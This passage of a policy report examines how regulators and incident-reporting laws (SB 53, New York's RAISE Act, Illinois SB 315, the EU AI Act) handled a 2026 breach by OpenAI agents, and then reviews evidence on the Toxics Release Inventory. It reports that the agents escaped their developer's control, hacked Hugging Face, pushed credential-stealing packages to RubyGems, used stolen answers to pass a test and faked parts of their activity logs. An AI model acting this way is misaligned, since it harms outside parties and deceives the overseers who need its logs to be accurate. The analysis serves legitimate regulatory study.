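The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It began its inquiry in the summer, disclosed it around the end of September and confirmed two weeks later that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026), *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

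| Date in 2026 | Demand | Legal theory | Days after OpenAI announced the breach (21 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI | Deceptive trade practices | 30 |
| 24 August | European Commission's first requests to providers | Compliance with the AI Act | 34 |
| 30 September | California's subpoena to OpenAI | State consumer-protection and other laws | 71 |
| By 15 October | FTC's demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Unfair or deceptive practices | 86 |
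| 26 October | FTC's demands for testimony from Anthropic executives | Unfair or deceptive practices | 97 |

Every lag is about two months longer if counted from the first warning signs inside OpenAI in late May. The one quick step came from 15 state attorneys general, who had told OpenAI by 4 August to preserve everything related to the hack (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)).

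The legal theory affects what officials can ask. A deception case needs a misleading statement or a concealment that mattered to customers, which is presumably why the FTC asks for marketing materials in a safety inquiry. Merken and Scarcella note that hiding a known weakness or making a claim about safeguards that proves inaccurate could count as deception. Even so, it is harder to bring a deception case against a developer that has promised the public very little about its testing, so consumer law gives companies some reason to say less about safety.

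California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also asks the court to make the company change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and these requests matter more.

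### Can officials ask the right questions?

One argument for relying on requests is that the dangers change quickly. The Commission designed its form for serious incidents in November 2025, before anyone had seen hundreds of agents share a message board. A year later, it could ask OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI had published research on that problem only weeks before. Revising a standing form to cover it would probably have taken much longer.

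But an authority can only ask about what it has heard of. Alabama's subpoena defines the breach by citing a blog post from each of the two companies. Its request about notes that agents "left … apparently for future versions" of themselves comes from a Reuters story, and three other requests quote OpenAI's own announcement. Alabama's lawyers could write good questions in August because OpenAI, Hugging Face and some journalists had already published the details they needed.

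A subpoena from June shows what can happen without such help. On June 12, a coalition of 42 attorneys general led by New York's served OpenAI with a broad subpoena. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* lists the subpoena's subjects as advertising, user data, the handling of minors, the model's tendency to flatter users, and safety policies. OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet without permission since late May, but most of these subjects were unrelated to that. The request about safety policies might in principle have uncovered it, though nothing in the reported list points to it.

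Defenders of reporting only on request can reply that a request can be broad. Alabama asked for every document about any other incident in which an OpenAI model had broken into a computer system. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No journalist had obtained the higher figure. This is the best evidence so far that requests work, but the investigators had a reason to ask only because one of those incidents had become public.

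Tips can also give an authority a reason to request information. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. An authority can also ask without any suspicion, as the Commission did in August. If it regularly asked every developer the same questions, it would in effect be requiring periodic reports.

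Regulators also need expertise to request the right information. A lawyer who does not know which documents matter may ask for "All Documents relating to the July 2026 Intrusion", and the reply could include the logs of more than a thousand agents. Alabama's demand came from the part of the attorney general's office that handles consumer complaints. The AI Office is better placed to make specific requests because it has its own safety staff, a new lead scientific adviser and the power to appoint experts. Officials elsewhere can draw on published reviews such as the one by METR and Redwood Research, though that review exists only because OpenAI invited it.

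### Who bears the cost?

Quarterly reports require work from every developer, including those with nothing to report, while a request requires work only from the company that receives it. With only a few authorities sending requests, most developers would receive none in most years, and officials would not have to read filings from companies that do not worry them.

A company that does receive an information request or subpoena can face a large burden. Alabama is asking for every earlier version of each document, with dozens of metadata fields for each file, delivered on disc or hard drive. By late October, OpenAI owed overlapping answers to at least four authorities. Curi reports that Anthropic told investors the FTC's inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

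It is less clear whether the burden of these requests falls on the developers that warrant suspicion. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment. The FTC subpoenaed these two companies first, and the Commission singled them out for further questions. Officials acted reasonably, since these were the incidents they knew about. But a developer with an undisclosed escape could conclude that disclosure had led to the demands and that saying nothing was less burdensome.

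Staying silent about an incident benefits a developer only while nobody else finds out. Hugging Face detected its intruder without help from OpenAI, and outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki. The FTC has also said that more companies will receive demands, which would weaken the link between disclosing an incident and facing consequences for it. How much this reassures a developer depends on the kind of incident. Another company may notice an attack on its systems, but silence keeps its advantage when a model tampers with its developer's own systems, because there is no outside victim to notice.

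An authority that can choose whom to ask can also choose for political reasons. Before the demand for its executives' testimony, Anthropic had warned in the filing for its share sale that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny. The demand arrived on the day the company was pitching the sale to investors, and Curi writes that the administration's focus appears to confirm the warning. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that California's lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

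Courts can limit this danger by reviewing a demand, although judges who accept *Morton Salt* will seldom look hard at an agency's motives. Having several authorities probably helps more. Alabama's Republican attorney general, California's Democratic one and the Commission, which answers to neither party, all questioned OpenAI after the same breach, so politics is a poor explanation for their questions. Political motives are harder to rule out when a single agency acts, confirms only one company's name and does so on the day of a share sale. A quarterly reporting duty for every developer above a threshold doesn't let officials choose which company must answer or when.

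### What kind of answer comes back?

The remaining argument for pull is that specific questions are hard to answer with boilerplate. A developer can describe its safeguards in the same few paragraphs every quarter. But Alabama asked OpenAI to describe the safety measures in the particular tests that led to the breach, and a general statement about taking safety seriously would not answer that. Follow-up questions make evasion harder, and the US securities regulator uses them in its comment letters on company filings. Testimony lets regulators ask them on the spot, which may be why the FTC moved from seeking documents to seeking testimony from executives within two weeks.

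California's experience was less encouraging. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are allegations, and OpenAI told Boone that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. But 47 days after serving the September subpoena, the state was still asking for the details and had gone to court.

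Lawyers were bound to write these answers. Article 91 explicitly allows it, though the company remains responsible if an answer is misleading. The American demands make caution especially likely, because the attorney general who asks what went wrong may also sue over it. In its complaint, California used OpenAI's own count of its incidents against the company. Any lawyer who reads that will advise the next client to be careful about volunteering a number. An authority that mainly wanted to learn from accidents would have to separate its questions from the threat of a lawsuit, and none of the American authorities did.

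Officials learn more from an evasive answer than from a company's silence when nobody has asked. Once a company has admitted to 80 incidents in response to a precise question, it can no longer appear to have nothing to report, and officials can reasonably infer from a refusal to describe the incidents that the details are bad. They can then act on that inference if they have a next step available. California's next step was a lawsuit, which may take years.

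Article 92 of the Act gives the Commission a quicker option, letting it test a model instead of relying on the company's description. In November, civil-society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders to urge its use. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power, evaluation results and similar matters. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, with fines and the removal of models from the market.

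## Standing duties to report in frontier AI law

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers report safety information before any official asks for it. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell outside their law, and New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way.

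### California's SB 53

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, puts most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Nearly all of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

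A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. A developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. The state can therefore enforce the framework, but the developer writes its own commitments, and it is harder to violate a commitment that is vague.

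The second duty is to publish a transparency report by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers don't have to publish this report for a model they use only internally, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model.

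The third duty covers internal models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter, or on "another reasonable schedule" if they tell the office in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a confidential portal that takes these summaries, as well as incident reports from developers and the public.

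The fourth duty, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, applies to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more after reporting may send an amended report but does not have to.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report its incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

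### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including the framework, the release report and the quarterly summaries, but sets a stricter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or, if earlier, of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

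Reports go to a new office, funded by the large developers, in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office must agree to any departure from the quarterly schedule. It can make rules and may consider requiring further reports, such as information gathered after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. New York's office may also share the quarterly summaries with other government bodies, which SB 53 does not authorise. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

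Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's law, SB 315, as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

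The audit adds verification to a reporting law, but it covers only the section of the act on frameworks, release reports and quarterly summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would examine incidents only indirectly, by checking whether the company followed the part of its framework on identifying and responding to them.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

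The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. The deadlines are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that have not signed can show compliance by other means.

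Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model's characteristics, risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy. After a serious incident, they have between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

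The reports must also contain far more than California's. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, they must include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role in those events, and an analysis of the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports and research papers, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. These duties partly cover incidents that the developer has not noticed.

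| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (Article 55 and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | To the AI Office, before the model goes on the market (Code) |
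| Internal-use risk summaries | Quarterly, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Quarterly, or on another reasonable schedule | No equivalent quarterly summary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | "Without undue delay" (Act); 2 to 15 days (Code) |
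| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ more than the deadlines. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine for a violation would be $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU. A large developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident in California would probably worry more about its reputation and lawsuits than about the fine.

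### The federal government's position

The United States came close to having a federal duty of this kind. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, proposed a quarterly reporting rule. Companies would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about topics such as security and safety test results, which they would have had 30 days to answer. The rule would have combined periodic reports with requests from the regulator, so that officials knew whom to ask and when. It rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

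In autumn 2026, developers made voluntary commitments, and a White House task force stated that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Neither is binding. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, and there is still no general federal disclosure law. A company that waited a month to disclose an incident would be going against the task force's statement, but that alone would not break the law.

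Such statements can still acquire legal force indirectly. If a company publicly promises to disclose incidents and then hides one, the FTC could use that in a deception case. SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and it violates SB 53 if it falls short. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that the federal government could not enforce itself, but only against developers that had opted in.

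Federal action could also weaken the duties the state imposes. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract with a developer.

### Why California's threshold was not met

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and the breach clearly does not fit three of them.

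One category covers accessing, changing or stealing a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) without authorisation, but only if death or bodily injury results. Nobody was hurt, and the only things the agents are known to have taken were Hugging Face's code and credentials.

Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The agents' behaviour matches two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A third category, loss of control of a frontier model, matches what happened almost exactly, but it also requires death or bodily injury.

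Finally, a developer must report if a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The duty applies only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception need not have caused harm.

Arnold and Llerena examined these parts in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents bypassed its restrictions and used stolen answers to finish its test. But the public record did not then show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and they might just have used every means available. The evidence became stronger on 26 August, when the review by METR and Redwood Research described agents that had faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had given his answer on 10 August,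 before that review.

The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, measured hacking skill, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach arguably falls outside the exception. Some accounts read the exception more broadly and treat it as decisive. KQED, for example, wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

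LawAI considers increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to satisfy. A model that can hack on its own is more dangerous, but so is almost any more capable model, and a breach with little financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties. However, the legislature named autonomous cyberattacks and escape from control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents had just managed both. A court could plausibly rule either way. LawAI also notes that public data do not settle the preliminary question of whether the internal model behind most of the attack exceeded the law's computing threshold.

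Snow's conclusion was therefore reasonable, but less certain than his wording suggests. The length of the deadline made no difference. OpenAI worked out its probable role on 20 July and announced the breach the next day, before a report would have been due in California (4 August) or under New York's 72-hour rule (23 July). New York's shorter deadline would not have produced a report either, because it applies to the same four categories.

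### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

OpenAI notified the EU about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but it is less clear whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that the drafters wrote this list for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

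Harm to property is the only category of harm in the Act that plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach. But "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none, so, read literally, the Act did not require a report.

The European Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and the Code contains similar wording. LawAI argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, meaning that a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The wording could be read more narrowly, but LawAI's reading is sensible and fits the purpose of telling regulators about new dangers. However, neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

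The second difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and the internal model behind most of the attack was never placed on it. Some of the agents, however, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released just before they got into Hugging Face's servers. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident within the Act, because an indirect role is enough and a report that left out the internal model would hardly contain the "relevant information". Another argument is that the Act's preamble, in *Recital 115* on the European Commission's website, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and development begins long before release.

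The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if every agent had run on the internal model. The EU's law therefore probably applied to this breach partly because of when OpenAI launched a different product. OpenAI reported the breach anyway, so no court has had to decide whether the law required it to.

### RubyGems and the visa applications

In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It did file a report about the German wiki.

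LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the silence about RubyGems. The incident fits the Commission's reading less easily than the Hugging Face breach did. Anyone can upload a package to a public registry, so the agents could do most of what they did without breaking in. An attempt to steal credentials might be only a near miss, and the Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether near misses count. A company therefore had reasonable legal grounds either to report the incident or to stay silent.

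The unintended visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October are a much milder case. They fall outside every duty described here, even though they affected the federal government. Nobody was hurt, nothing suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic, and filling in a public form is not a cybersecurity breach.

Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, but OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about the RubyGems incident, an attempt to steal programmers' credentials. The comparison is loose because the companies faced different authorities and audiences. Still, if reporting depended on how dangerous an event was, the RubyGems incident would have been reported first. Where the law does not cover an event or is unclear, what gets reported depends largely on each company's attitude to disclosure.

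### Too narrow, or a sensible start?

LawAI's main criticism of SB 53 is that its reporting thresholds are too high or too uncertain. The state will not need a report to learn of an incident that has killed 50 people. The deception category avoids this problem, but it requires a developer to judge whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because officials need reports to make that judgement.

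LawAI also criticises the limits on what California's Office of Emergency Services can do with a report under SB 53. The office cannot use the law to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. It may share a report within government, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw in a service that fetches software packages. Other developers presumably run similar services, and a confidential report to the state would not have warned them.

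GovAI's brief, published in September, extends the criticism to Europe. The public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had attacked, and developers that disclosed them voluntarily. Several jurisdictions already had reporting duties, so GovAI infers that those duties have important gaps. The brief also says that the EU requires neither an independent investigation of an incident nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Both organisations want the law to cover near misses and incidents during testing.

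SB 53's defenders say it was never meant to do all this. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. A California State Assembly committee's analysis described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety. Brookings explains that this approach starts with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing a valuable technology. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

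A narrow duty also gives developers less reason to avoid testing and spares officials from reading about trivial faults. The second benefit is modest. Even if five companies each reported 80 incidents, roughly the number OpenAI reportedly gave California, the state would receive 400 short reports, which a small team could read.

A bigger problem with the argument about building evidence is that it depends on reports coming in. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing annual incident summaries in January 2027, but it will have nothing to summarise if no incident has met the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The published frameworks and release reports do give outsiders something to examine, whatever their quality.

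Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires an annual review of only three of its definitions, those of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition that excluded the Hugging Face breach is not among them, and changing it takes new legislation. Executive order N-9-26 has since directed state agencies to recommend a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents of this kind. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

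OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. According to the technology writer Goryachev, the company opposed SB 53 before it passed, but on 22 August it urged California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The request may well be sincere, but it is also in OpenAI's interest, because OpenAI had already suffered the consequences of disclosure and a duty on every developer would make its rivals disclose too.

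OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes it as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify. RubyGems might, because the word "could" seems to cover failed attempts to steal credentials. The visa applications would not, and the German wiki probably would not unless the agents could reach confidential information there. The definition also leaves out anything agents do to their own developer, so under its own proposal OpenAI would have had nothing to report if the agents had stopped in July after breaking into the company's systems.

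## Toxic release inventories

SB 53 relies mainly on transparency, an approach American lawmakers tried long before AI. The best-known example is the Toxics Release Inventory, an annual public list of the toxic chemicals that individual factories, mines and power stations release into the air, water and ground. Companies have had to report these releases since 1988, but the inventory does not limit them. Economists have therefore had decades to study whether publicity changed what the companies did.

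In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people that night and thousands more later. The next year, a similar plant in West Virginia had a serious chemical release. Congress responded in 1986 by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, according to *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the inventory.

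Part of the act required plants to tell officials which chemicals they stored and where, so that firefighters and hospitals could prepare for accidents. The inventory, in section 313, mostly concerns routine releases, and its annual totals would not have warned anyone about Bhopal. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, write that regulators also hoped publicity would reduce toxic releases, which they had no effective rules to limit. But expectations were low. According to Beierle (2003), in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure*, the law passed with little attention, and the Environmental Protection Agency considered the inventory outside its core work until the reported figures began to fall.

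### Who reports, and where the figures come from

A facility must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees, and makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year. It fills in a separate form for each chemical, giving the pounds released to air, water and land, the amounts it recycled, treated or burned for energy, and anything it did to produce less waste.

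By the first deadline, 1 July 1988, more than 19,000 manufacturing plants had sent in over 74,000 forms covering 1987, according to EPA (2015). The list of chemicals has since grown from about 300 to 799, plus 33 categories of related chemicals, and EPA has added industries such as mining and electricity generation. In August 2025, EPA (2025) published preliminary figures for more than 21,000 facilities.

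Many of the figures are estimates. Beierle notes that industry, citing cost, won the right to estimate releases instead of monitoring them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe one method, in which a plant subtracts the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. A small error in either amount can cause a large error in the estimate. Suppose a plant buys 1,000,000 pounds of a solvent, calculates that 990,000 pounds went into its products, and reports a release of 10,000. If the products contain 980,000 pounds, an error of about 1%, the plant has released twice what it reported.

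Toxic release data get little checking. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) found that EPA had no quality assurance for the data until the reports for 1996, and that its surveys then covered only about 50 plants. Some plants reported total releases smaller than the sum of their releases to air, water and land. Researchers widely regard the 1987 figures as unreliable and often leave them out.

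### The fall in reported releases

Reported releases fell 43% between 1988 and 1999, according to Bui and Mayer, and 46% over the program's first 11 years, according to Beierle. EPA later called the inventory "one of the most effective environmental programs ever legislated by Congress".

It is hard to credit the law with the fall in toxic releases because nobody tracked them systematically before it. Releases could already have been falling by 5% a year since 1980, a rate that adds up to a 43% fall over 11 years. The law also applied to every state at once, so there is no comparison group.

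Bui looked for other causes in oil refineries, whose technology is stable and well understood. Between 1988 and 1995 their toxic releases to the air fell by about 40%, though the industry had not cut production. For three major groups of toxic materials, the average refinery used more in 1992 than in 1987 but released less, so the plants do seem to have become cleaner. But their toxic air releases were closely correlated with their emissions of ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which other laws already restricted. Toxic releases also fell as refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants, so the equipment they bought to comply with those laws apparently caught toxic chemicals as well. Bui concludes that publicity may have contributed to the fall but was not the only cause.

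Recent figures are no easier to interpret. EPA (2024) reports that facilities released 3.3 billion pounds of listed chemicals in 2022, 21% less than in 2013. According to EPA's *Trends in Releases*, metal mines contributed most to this decline by disposing of less waste on land, but production rates and the composition of raw materials also affect the totals. Electric utilities drove a 26% fall in air releases. They burned much less coal over that decade, mainly because gas was cheap, and publicity probably contributed little.

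### Share prices and what companies did next

Since the totals could not isolate the effect of publicity, researchers turned to the stock market. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, measured how far companies' share prices departed from their expected levels on the day in June 1989 when EPA first published the inventory's figures. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value that day. This is small for a large manufacturer, but it suggests that investors had learned something. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, but the coverage does not seem to have caused the losses, because companies in Hamilton's study lost about as much whether or not the press had covered their pollution, as Laguna (2009) points out in *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes*.

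A fall in share price matters for public health only if the company then pollutes less. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most when the 1987 figures came out in June 1989 later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This fits the idea that investors punished polluters and managers responded. But errors in the first year's figures could also explain part of the pattern. A company that had overestimated its 1987 releases would have looked unusually dirty, and would have reported a large cut once it corrected its method, even if it was polluting as much as before.

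Bui found a statistical problem with the share-price studies. They treated each company's loss as separate evidence, but every company's figures came out on the same day. Bad news about the economy or the price of oil that day may push down the shares of 100 companies together, which is closer to one observation than to 100. When Bui allowed for this, she found no significant loss for oil companies. Her test covers only one industry, so it does not refute the studies of all the companies in the inventory, but it makes their results less certain.

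Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, accepts that the inventory made companies cleaner but says nobody fully understands how. Investors might have been reacting to the companies' damaged reputations, or just to the fines and clean-up costs they now expected. He warns that without knowing which, nobody can assume another disclosure law will work as well.

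Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998), in *Toxics Release Information*, studied chemical companies whose shares fell significantly in the day after each year's toxic release figures came out between 1990 and 1994. Companies that suffered these losses later released less at their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, and the effect on the total amount of toxic waste they generated was negligible. A specialist site may treat waste more safely than the plant would. Still, a reader who looked only at releases from the plant would have seen a big improvement in a company that was producing about as much toxic waste as before.

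Later work complicates the explanation based on investors. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied plants after EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the list, which forced thousands of plants to publish new figures. Plants owned by private firms improved faster than others, which is hard to explain by share prices because private firms have no traded shares. Large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones. The inventory's headline total counts a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a deadly one, so a firm can improve its total by starting with whichever emissions are cheapest to cut.

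More recently, Eng, Fikru and Vichitsarawong (2021), in *The Impact of Toxic Chemical Releases and their Management on Financial Performance*, found that reducing emissions, treating toxic chemicals or burning them for energy had more significant financial effects for companies that consistently had to report. For these same companies, however, recycling toxic chemicals was associated with worse financial results. Investors and customers therefore still seem to respond to how companies handle their waste, but not always by rewarding the cleanest option.

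Bui argues that the pressure on companies to clean up came mainly from state and local governments, not investors. Refineries in states that had set numerical targets for reducing the listed chemicals released significantly less toxic waste for their size than refineries elsewhere. These states may have had stricter officials in general, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the targets. But officials did use the data. Beierle notes that EPA's air office drew on the inventory to help strengthen the toxic pollutant provisions of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, and then to write standards under them.

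### Comparing the reports with the air

EPA also measures some chemicals in the air with its own monitors, so outsiders can compare part of the inventory with independent data. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) made this comparison in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* and found that the monitors did not always show similar drops when companies reported large drops in emissions. A mismatch does not prove that a plant misreported, because monitors also pick up emissions from traffic and other plants, and the wind changes what reaches them. But if all the reported cuts had been real, the monitors should have shown more of them.

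Their other test uses the first digits of the numbers. In many large sets of naturally occurring figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who invent or guess numbers usually fail to reproduce it. De Marchi and Hamilton expected the companies' reports to show this kind of pattern wherever the monitors' readings did, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not. Both chemicals are heavily regulated, so companies had more reason than usual to worry about the consequences of reporting a high figure.

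Reporting thresholds can make releases seem to vanish without anyone misreporting. Suppose a plant must report a chemical if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. It uses 10,500 pounds and releases 2,000 of them. If it then cuts its use by 10%, to 9,450 pounds, it no longer has to report, and its releases in the inventory fall from 2,000 pounds to zero. If releases shrink in proportion to use, they actually fall by only 200 pounds.

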